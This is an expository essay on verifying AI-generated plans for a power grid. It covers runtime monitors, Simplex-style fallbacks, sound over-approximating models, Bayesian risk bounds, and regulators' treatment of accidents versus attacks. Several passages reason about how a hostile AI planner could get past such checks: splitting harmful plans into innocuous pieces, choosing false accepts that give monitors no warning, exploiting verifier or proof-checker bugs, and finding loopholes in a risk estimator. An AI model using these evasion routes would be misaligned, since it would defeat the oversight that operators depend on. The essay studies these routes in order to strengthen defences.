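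Suppose a line overloads only after two surprises in the same plan, and operators can undo the effect of a single surprise before the next plan starts. If surprises occur independently, with a chance of one in 10,000 at each step, a thousand-step plan has about a one in 210 chance of containing at least two. If the same thousand steps are split into a hundred ten-step plans, the chance that any plan contains at least two is about one in 22,000.

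Short plans are worse at preventing harm that appears later. A plan could meet this hour's peak demand by draining the grid's batteries, leaving no safe way to meet a higher peak in the next hour. A verifier that checks only the first hour would pass it, even with a perfect model. A hostile planner could also divide a harmful plan into pieces that each look harmless. To prevent this, the specification has to require that each plan leave the grid in a state from which safe operation can continue.

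### Comparing predictions with observations

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the proof's model is adequate, but engineers can test the model's adequacy while the machine is running. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes the principle behind ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from verified models. The monitor checks whether the model allows the current sensor readings to follow from the previous ones. If it doesn't, a fallback controller takes over.

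*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives a simple example, a model in which a quantity $x$ grows at the rate $x^2+x$. A reading of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but 2 followed by a lower reading doesn't.

A monitor has to act before harm becomes inevitable. Mitsch and Platzer consider a car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. A monitor that waited for the gap to shrink to a foot would act too late, and, unlike in pure software, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". The monitor therefore has to compare the gap with the car's stopping distance at its current speed. On the grid, the monitor would have to react when a line's load started to differ from the prediction, rather than wait for the line to overheat.

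Monitors are better at catching bad commands than errors in the model. If a command breaks the verified rules, the monitor can replace it before it has any effect, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe. If the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only afterwards, from its readings. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had stepped in when the departure began. A monitor that takes readings every second may be a second late, which matters little for a line that takes minutes to overheat but a great deal for a generator that trips at once. Unmeasured variables are harder still, because the monitor has to infer them from others. Without voltage readings, for example, it would have to look for signs of high voltage in the loads.

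Bian and Abate's work also implies a limit on any monitor. Suppose someone watches a single run and has to guess whether it came from the model or from reality, when each is equally likely. If the distance between the two distributions over runs is $f$, the best possible guesser is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

With a maximum error of one in 10,000 per step, $f$ is at most 0.095 after a thousand steps, so even the best monitor would guess correctly only about 55 per cent of the time. For chance errors, this low accuracy is less worrying than it sounds, because the same small distance limits how much more likely a violation can be in reality than in the model. Operators can also combine the evidence from many runs.

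But the harm may lie entirely in the part of the run not yet observed. An hour-long plan might match the model exactly for 59 minutes and trip the generators in the last minute. Until then $f$ is zero, and no monitor can do better than chance.

### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

A monitor is of little use without something safe to switch to. In the traditional Simplex architecture, a trusted decision module watches an unverified "advanced" controller and hands over to a verified baseline controller when danger approaches. A provably safe baseline controller can be hard to build, so Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed a version in which nobody has to verify either controller. The decision module always holds a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. Each time step then works as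 follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety, for instance by steering a car to the roadside and stopping.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to check that the sequence is permanently safe. This means that the system would stay within its limits at every step, and would remain within them if the last command repeated forever.
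4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old sequence.
5. The module carries out the first command of the stored sequence and moves on to the next.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module is correct. The module only replaces one permanently safe sequence with another, so it always has one in reserve. On the grid, a hostile planner acting as the advanced controller could then waste the operators' time but not cause an overload.

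But the decision module is correct only if the sequences it accepts are permanently safe in reality, so it needs an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this requirement too burdensome, since conventional control theory makes the same assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for F-16 fighters, one of their test cases, whose simulated dynamics came from an aerospace textbook. For a learned model of a power grid, however, the model's accuracy is the point in dispute. The design protects against any planner only if the decision module's model is accurate.

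It may even make those errors matter more. In one simulation, fifteen F-16s flew towards one another across a circle, and the module had to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart. The closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet. In a case with four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance system, which had no such module, kept them 5,342 feet apart, but the new design let them come within 1,600 feet. Mehmood and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the module interferes with the planned routes only as much as necessary. The aircraft were still well outside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision, but the new design had removed most of the extra distance that the older system left for errors. In a case with three aircraft, however, the older system let two of them come within 175 feet, and the new design kept them 1,602 feet apart.

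The module can allow for some error in its model by checking every outcome within a stated range of disturbances, as the next section discusses. The model also has less to get right because the module checks one command from the planner followed by a retreat to safety, instead of a long plan the planner devised. If the retreat leads back to a configuration that operators have often run, the model mostly has to be accurate about familiar situations. The planner still has some influence because its earlier commands determine where each retreat starts.

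This is a real improvement for chance errors. If a line trips unexpectedly, the operators don't have to work out a retreat under pressure. The retreat fails if the same error affects it too, for example because the model underestimates the heating of a line that the retreat relies on. It also fails if the harm shows too late. Suppose a plan slowly raises the voltage while every line load matches the prediction. By the time the generators trip, the stored sequence may no longer be safe.

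A hostile planner would concentrate on errors of this late kind. Suppose a monitor and a fallback together prevent the overload in 99 per cent of false accepts and miss the 1 per cent that give no warning. For a planner that picks plans at random, the risk falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. A planner that can tell which false accepts give no warning will submit only those plans. They make up one in 100 million candidates, compared with one in a million for all false accepts, so the planner has to search a hundred times as many candidates for the same chance of finding one. This is a serious obstacle if it draws candidates at random, but not if it can construct such a plan directly.

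## Models built to err only on the safe side

It may be infeasible to build a model of a power grid whose error is small in every state. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that the model can be imprecise, as long as its predicted outcomes always include the real one. If the verifier approves a plan only when every predicted outcome is acceptable, it may make false rejections but never false accepts.

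### What a sound model has to include

A model of this kind is a sound over-approximation. Let $W(s,a)$ be the set of states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $M(s,a)$ the set of states that the model allows. The model is sound if, for every state and action,

$$W(s,a)\subseteq M(s,a).$$

The real state after the first step of a plan is then one that the model allows. The same is true of every later step, so every real run of the plan is among the runs the model allows. If the verifier has shown that none of those runs violates the specification, no real run will violate it.

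This proof assumes nothing about the planner. A planner that tries ten million plans, or has perfect information about the grid, will find no false accept because none exists. The guarantee also doesn't weaken with each step, as the bound $(1-d)^n$ did. A sound model can even have a maximum error of 1, for instance if it predicts an overload that could never happen, but such an error can only make the verifier reject a good plan.

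For models whose states are less detailed than the world's, Dalrymple and colleagues require that whatever a real state can turn into correspond to something the model allows next. A power grid model that records only a broad band for each line's load must therefore allow for everything that could follow from any load in that band.

The guarantee depends on the predicted set containing what actually happens. If reality leaves that set with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance of staying safe for $n$ steps is again at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Engineers who can't prove that their model is sound still have to estimate how often reality leaves the set.

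### Ranges without probabilities

Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic if it lists possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. Suppose ten districts each draw between 4 and 6 megawatts through a line that can carry 55. If each district's demand is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the chance of an overload is about one in 400. A nondeterministic model includes only the ranges, which allow all ten districts to draw 6 megawatts at once. The verifier rejects the plan because that total of 60 megawatts would overload the line.

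This caution is useful when something affects all the districts at once, though it looks wasteful otherwise. If the plan lowers the local price of electricity and every household charges its car at the same time, the figure of one in 400 is no longer valid, but 60 megawatts is still a correct upper limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to model people, because a readable model is unlikely to predict them accurately. The model would give a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps random, and the verifier would check the plan against every behaviour in the set. Ammann adds that one model can use probabilities for some quantities and just limits for others. For example, a safety proof may need only a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact.

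### Intervals for the line loads

For a switching plan, a sound model could give each line's load as an interval. Suppose the planner offers three plans, with invented figures. Plan A delivers 950 megawatts and loads its busiest line to a predicted 97 per cent of the limit. Plan B delivers 900 megawatts and reaches 92 per cent, and plan C delivers 820 megawatts and reaches 80 per cent. The real load can differ from the prediction by up to four percentage points, and under plan A the real load would be 101 per cent. The verifier adds a margin to each prediction and accepts a plan if the upper end of the interval is at most 100 per cent.

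| Margin (points) | Upper end, plan A | Upper end, plan B | Upper end, plan C | Most power from an accepted plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99 | 94 | 82 | 950 MW |
| 5 | 102 | 97 | 85 | 900 MW |
| 10 | 107 | 102 | 90 | 820 MW |
| 25 | 122 | 117 | 105 | none |

With a margin of two points, the model isn't sound, and a planner looking for the most power picks the one plan that overloads a line. A margin of five makes the model sound, but the chosen plan delivers 50 megawatts less. A margin of ten loses another 80 megawatts and adds no safety unless the engineers were wrong about the four points. At 25 points the model is still sound, but no plan passes, so the operator has to leave the grid as it is, even if that is dangerous.

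Long plans make this harder. If the margin has to grow by one point with every step, plan C passes for 20 steps and then fails. Uncertainty now widens the interval instead of lowering the probability of safety, as it would have in the earlier bounds.

Some false alarms are avoidable. Suppose two lines together always carry 150 megawatts, and each carries between 70 and 80. A verifier that treats the two ranges separately has to allow for 160 megawatts at the substation where the lines meet, even though the total is always 150. If the model also records that the loads add up to 150, the false alarm disappears. Much of the skill in building sound models is in keeping facts like this without making the check too slow.

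The four-point limit presumably holds only while the generators stay connected. If a plan can raise the voltage enough to trip them, a sound model's intervals must cover the line loads after the trip, even if the model has no variable for voltage. Engineers who thought of this could add voltage to the model or widen the intervals, probably until they were useless. If nobody thought of it, they would keep the five-point margin and believe that the model was sound.

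### Judging a plan by the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

Instead of choosing the limits by hand, engineers could try to learn from data which possibilities to take seriously. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives a probabilistic version of the same guarantee. Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Most of the theories could underestimate the risk, so the method uses the highest risk that any of them predicts. The true risk can't be higher than that, because the correct theory is among them.

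A Bayesian learner weights hypotheses by how plausible they are. It gives each one a prior weight before seeing any data, then raises or lowers that weight according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened, which yields the posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The hypotheses they keep form the set $I^\alpha$, and they judge each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis in that set.

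Let $i^*$ be the true hypothesis and $P(i^*)$ its prior weight. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,i^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,i)$$

at every time and for every action $x$, given the data so far.

To prove this, they show that 1 divided by the posterior weight of the truth never rises on average as data come in. They compare this quantity to the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money by holding. The chance that such a price ever multiplies by $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by waiting for the rise and then selling. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. This bound is more than $\alpha$, and all the weights add up to 1, so the truth then always stays in the set, and the set's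 most pessimistic member can't understate the risk.

The bound covers all actions at once, so $\delta$, the chance that the data are misleading, stays the same whether the planner considers two plans or ten million. On the vulnerability view, verification needs this kind of guarantee, which an average error rate can't provide.

But high confidence requires a low $\alpha$, which can make the verifier too cautious. If the truth began with a weight of one in 1,000 and the operator wants 99 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100,000. Suppose three hypotheses about a switching plan remain. The first has a weight of 0.9 and puts the risk of an overload at 0.0001, the second has a weight of 0.099 and puts it at 0.001, and the third has a weight of 0.001 and puts it at 0.5. The weighted average risk is about 0.0007. With $\alpha=0.01$, the third hypothesis drops out and the verifier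 uses 0.001. With $\alpha=0.0005$, the third hypothesis stays in and the verifier uses 0.5.

The operator also has to guess $P(i^*)$ without knowing which hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis leaves out voltage, the truth has a weight of zero and no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the learner then converges on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. But the hypothesis that best predicts everyday data can still be badly wrong about a rare overload, as the cart model that left out the wall would have been.

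### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined each lever's average payout, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. The player preferred levers that seemed to pay well. If any payout went over a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds for each version of the guardrail.

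The guardrail blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so the player rarely died but won little, while with $\alpha$ close to 1 it blocked little and the player often died. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For 99 per cent confidence, the formula would have required $\alpha$ to be just under one in 100,000, which is at the cautious end of the range.

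With a high $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated it for levers with a true risk of one half. Checking only how often the estimate was on the safe side would not have revealed this. The experiment was easy in one respect, since the true hypothesis was always on the list of hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses can fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is dangerous. They also expect to use a neural network to estimate the bound, and ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The proof covers every action only if the weights and risks are computed correctly, so an approximate estimator would again contain errors that a planner could search for.

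Their treatment of tampering is more encouraging. The hypothesis that a line overloaded and the hypothesis that the meter recorded an overload make the same predictions while the meter works, so no data from a working meter can separate them. A low enough $\alpha$ keeps both hypotheses. If tampering with the meter counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the cautious rule can block the first attempt at tampering, before there are any examples to learn from.

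### Whether useful sound models can exist

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that any of this will work outside narrow settings. He called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous model, like the grid model with the 25-point margin, is sound only because it rules out almost nothing. He complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but to powerful general AI when they explain why the work matters. He liked the idea of run-time monitors but thought they would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

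The complaint about monitors is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", because the proof depends on the model being sound. It is a weaker objection to the design, since a monitor can sometimes reveal when the model is unsound. The doubt about feasibility is harder to answer, because nobody in the exchange could point to a sound model of anything as complicated as a national grid.

Andrew Dickson argued that proofs concern symbols, and that a proof about the world needs rules and measurements that nobody has. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified its landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it. He was even more doubtful about predicting whether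 a new virus would harm people. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replied that this confuses precision with soundness. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible simulation, but she argued that showing a virus can't infect anyone would only require checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair let the virus in, it would be harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it is an over-approximation.

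This example shows that a sound model can be much simpler than an exact one, and also how such a model can fail. Dickson had mentioned a second route to harm: someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann's test covers only sequences that use their own proteins to enter cells. The test might be sound for infection, but a sequence that does harm another way could still pass it.

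Ammann's other example supports soundness less well. Google DeepMind used a simulation to train a robot to play table tennis against people. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and Ammann acknowledged that it had no certified limit on its error. A model good enough to train a competent player may have a low average error but still rule out some things that really happen.

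Ammann recommends the approach only for domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It suits problems involving people only where their actions average out over large numbers, and she does not think it can make chatbots safe. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, presumably because they could act through effects that no model includes. These limits exclude much of what Hatfield-Dodds objected to. They leave open how much a society would gain from safe AI in the remaining domains if less restricted systems were running elsewhere.

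### Flaws that nobody knows about yet

A commenter on an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan raised a problem that good science doesn't solve. Suppose someone wants only a screen that reliably shows which program is running on their computer. An AI system might change what the screen shows by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. The commenter asked whether a sound model would have to contain every unknown flaw, or someone would have to verify all the hardware and software first.

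Such flaws are not rare. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that an AI system found twelve in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that three of them were between 25 and 27 years old. A model that treated the library as correct would have been unsound for all that time.

Another participant answered that the model needn't list the flaws. It could return "maybe" for any action that goes beyond what it covers, and the verifier would reject that action. Approving an action would then require proof that it is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, rather than proof that the computer has none. The commenter found this more promising, but still doubted that anyone could do it while letting the AI do useful work.

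How well this works depends on the kind of plan. A planner that can output only a list of twenty switch settings has little room to attack the control computer, far less than one that outputs a program, and engineers could test every possible list on that computer for flaws. Steve Omohundro suggested a similar restriction for machines that make DNA. They would produce only sequences on a list approved by a safety board, so nobody would have to predict the effects of a new one. Limiting the planner to configurations that operators have already run would likewise make a grid model easier to keep sound.

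### Where the faults lay in verified software

Programmers have been proving software correct against models of its surroundings for long enough to have a track record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, by running randomly generated programs through several of them and comparing the results. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

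Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Six bugs in its front end, which the proofs didn't cover, made it produce wrong results. Two more bugs made it produce impossible instructions, because its description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number. After the main developer extended the proofs to more of the front end, they tested the compiler for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong results. They found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

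Later testing with the same test generator found other failures. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer described cases that the compiler did not handle, which made it stop with an internal error. These errors were on the safe side because a compiler that stops produces no faulty program to run.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of looking. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

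Many of the eleven came from optimistic assumptions about the systems' surroundings. The developers of one system assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and the system crashed when one didn't. The developers of another assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message, although their system used a kind of connection that can do both. A nondeterministic model of the network would have allowed for lost, repeated and split messages, and the proofs would have failed until the developers handled those cases.

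That remedy wouldn't have helped with every bug. One server crashed because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover stack memory, much as a model of line loads doesn't include voltage.

IronFleet, one of the three systems, had a bug in its specification, which didn't require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The program had a safeguard that ensured this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch it off, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this safeguard.

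### AI tools and the same pattern

AI tools have since made the search much faster. In 2026, a programmer writing on kirancodes.me set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Over a weekend, the agent ran 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and it found a way to make lean-zip itself stop working. According to passages quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, and no specification covered the flaw in lean-zip. The compression theorem applies only to files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

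Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a similar attack on zlib, an ordinary compression library without such proofs. The model found bugs in zlib's own code that occur in valid states, which arise only when the operating system holds up the flow of data. The two cases fit the older pattern, though they are not a controlled comparison because the tools and targets differed.

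| Software | Faults found in what the proofs covered | Faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | No wrong results | Six in the unverified front end, two from the description of the processor |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | No protocol bugs | Eleven in the connecting layer, two in specifications, three in tools |
| lean-zip, 2026 | No memory errors | One in the runtime, one from a missing specification |

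On the component-failure view, this is a success. Proof removed whole classes of faults common in other software. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified systems, although they warn against comparing totals because those systems were much larger and had many more users. The remaining faults were also easier to look for, because they were mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code. The researchers built tests for that code that detect 13 of the 16 faults.

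Safety engineers disagreed about how much credit the proofs deserve. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Faria (2017) stressed that eight months of searching had found no protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied that the proper comparison was with software checked by other methods at the same cost, a comparison none of these studies made.

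An engineer who takes the vulnerability view would point out that, in the same table, all three distributed systems rested on at least one false assumption, and an attacker needs only one. Fonseca and colleagues explain the strength of proof as a kind of redundancy, since a verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching gap. That should rarely happen by chance. But in IronFleet's tools, a crash in one component could make the verifier approve any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. A programmer who knew this could have made the matching mistake on purpose. An AI planner is in the programmer's position because it writes what the verifier checks.

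Even the part that checks proofs can have such a gap. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* reports an error in the core of Lean that could let it accept false proofs. A failed attempt to refute a famous conjecture about whole numbers with AI exposed the error, and the developers soon fixed it. Such errors are very rare, and apparently nobody was trying to deceive the checker when this one was found. Still, it is a reason to qualify Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that nobody can fake a valid proof, because a planner may need only a proof that the checker accepts.

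The record of verified software probably makes world models look more reliable than they are. In the distributed systems, most of what mattered was inside the program, where the proofs applied. The faults were in the assumptions about the outside, which were few enough to test one by one. A grid switching plan depends mostly on things outside the program, such as the lines, the weather, the generators and the customers. The world model has to make assumptions about all of these, so nearly the whole system is open to the same kind of fault.

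## How other fields assess accidents and attacks

Reactors, chemical plants and aircraft can suffer both accidents and attacks, so their regulators, like the designers of a plan checker, have had to decide whether to treat flaws as component failures or as security vulnerabilities. Most do both, but in separate rules. For accidents they set a numerical target, and for attacks they usually describe an attacker the owner must withstand.

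### Nuclear reactors

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators began to specify how rare reactor accidents should be. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts this history in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1983 the commission adopted the objective that, for each year a reactor runs, the risk of its core melting on a large scale should normally be below one in 10,000. Its final policy of 1986 omitted that objective but proposed a guideline of less than one in a million per year for a large release of radioactive material. If a reactor's core melted as often as the 1983 limit allows, the containment building would have to prevent a large release at least 99 times out of 100 to meet the 1986 guideline.

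The 1986 policy excluded sabotage from these goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk. In 1980 the commission's advisers had said that sabotage and earthquakes were among the reasons it would be difficult to show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than one in 10,000.

For sabotage, regulators instead specify a "design basis threat". Under *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in July 2026, plant owners must prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy and carry automatic weapons and explosives. The attackers may have help from an insider, enter at several points at once, and use vehicle bombs on land or water. Owners must also prepare for a cyber attack. The text contains no probabilities, and an owner can't avoid these requirements by arguing that such an attack would happen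 only once in a million years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) withheld the finer details from the public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) required owners to defend against this attacker "with high assurance".

The specification also has an upper limit. Under a separate rule, owners do not have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government.

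Regulators may soon bring the rules for accidents and attacks closer together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes replacing "high assurance" in security rules with "reasonable assurance", the term used for accidents. The commission had decided in 2016 that the two terms were equivalent in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Under the proposal, owners could also base their defences on "achievable target sets", which are groups of equipment that the specified attacker could disable and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above a set dose. An owner who showed, without relying on guards or operators to step in, that a plant had no such set would be exempt from the rest of the main section on physical protection.

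The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that, under proposed US rules, guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident did. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

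### Industrial control and aircraft

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes separate standards for accidents and attacks in industrial plants. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) grades a safety function by how often it fails when needed. IEC 62443 grades defences by the attacker they should withstand. Its part 3-3 (2013) uses the security levels shown here.

| Level | Safety: chance of failing when needed | Security: what the system should withstand |
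|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

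The relay in the grid example, which fails one time in 1,000, would just fall within safety level 2. Each higher safety level cuts the permitted failure rate tenfold, whereas each higher security level requires protection against a more capable attacker, and the two scales can't be converted into each other. A relay that fails only one time in 50,000 might still have a remote password that an unskilled attacker could guess.

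IEC 61508 also treats software differently from hardware. Engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, but for software design faults they follow prescribed development methods, which become stricter at each higher safety integrity level. Errors in a world model are design faults too, so assigning them a rate of one in 10,000 extends the component-failure view further than this standard does.

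Aviation sets a stricter limit. American and European rules require a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Regulators derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. They wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident in ten million hours, and assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which leaves one in a billion for each. A grid operator who carries out one plan an hour, with one false accept in 100,000, has overloads 10,000 times as often as this limit allows for each type of catastrophic failure, though most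 overloads would do far less harm than a plane crash.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted a separate rule on hacking in 2020. It requires manufacturers to protect an aircraft's systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft, by identifying the risks, assessing them and reducing them where necessary. The rule sets no numerical rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration had imposed special conditions on individual aircraft designs before it proposed a similar rule in 2024. Neither agency could have derived a rate for hacking as regulators did for system failures, because there is no comparable record of hacked airliners.

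### The dispute over bioterrorism risk

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to assign probabilities to attacks. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) reports that the department finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006 and intended it to guide priorities for research and preparation. The assessment used an event tree, which breaks an attack into branching steps, such as which disease agent the terrorists choose and how they release it. Experts gave each branch a probability, even where the branch was a terrorist's decision. Analysts then multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of the harm.

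In August 2006, the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, convened a committee to review the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The committee also questioned how the department had modelled terrorists. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) lists the failure to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries among the main shortcomings. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) prepared a technical response while the committee's report was still a draft.

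Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, published an alternative with two co-authors in 2010. In their model, the defender first decides what to invest in, the attacker then chooses the most damaging attack given those defences, and finally the defender responds. Chance still determines whether an attack succeeds and how much harm it does, but the model derives the attacker's choice from the attacker's aims instead of assigning it a fixed probability. To compare two investments, an analyst works out the attacker's best choice after each one.

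In an invented example, terrorists can use agent A, which would kill 500 people on average, or agent B, which would kill 400. Experts think 80 per cent of attackers would choose A. The government can afford either a vaccine that reduces A's toll to 100 or a treatment that reduces both tolls by 40 per cent.

| Defence | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Average, 80% choose A | Attacker chooses the deadlier agent |
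|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 400 | 480 | 500 |
| Vaccine for A | 100 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| Treatment for both | 300 | 240 | 288 | 300 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks much better because it cuts the expected deaths per attack by two thirds. But an attacker who knows about the vaccine will switch to B, and then the vaccine saves only 100 lives per attack while the treatment saves 200. The government spent its money on the wrong defence because it assumed the probabilities were fixed.

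Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They thought that no single method was likely to be enough for such a new subject, and that analysts should keep event trees among their tools. The example partly supports them, because the fault is keeping the 80 per cent fixed after the defences change. Analysts could instead ask the experts what attackers would do once the vaccine existed. If the experts thought that more than about 63 per cent would then choose B, the event tree would also favour the treatment. The model of a calculating attacker is also weak, because it assumes that attackers know the death tolls, want to maximise them and can obtain either agent. Against a group that could make only A, the vaccine would be the better choice.

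Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who had both served on the committee, raised a more fundamental objection in 2011. Even if the defender's experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated, the attacker may know something they don't and will act on it. Similarly, a hostile planner that can recognise false accepts will exploit them, however accurate the operator's figure of one in 100,000 is.

Some analysts have tried to combine game theory and risk analysis. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid in which the defender models the attacker's decision without assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender still has to judge how likely each of the attacker's possible actions is. The paper notes that the tension between the two approaches extends well beyond counterterrorism.

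### Why attacks have no natural rate

In a draft textbook on computer security, Fred Schneider (2007) explains how attacks differ from component failures. Components fail because of natural events such as earthquakes and stray particles, whose rates are "beyond mortal control". Attackers respond to incentives, so attacks increase as people depend more on computers and computers become more attractive targets.

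Data on attacks are also poor. Schneider notes that there were no authoritative figures on successful attacks, because some victims can't disclose them without losing public trust and others have reasons to exaggerate the cost. Even perfect records would cover only past attackers facing past defences, and a new defence can make those records misleading, as the example of the two disease agents shows.

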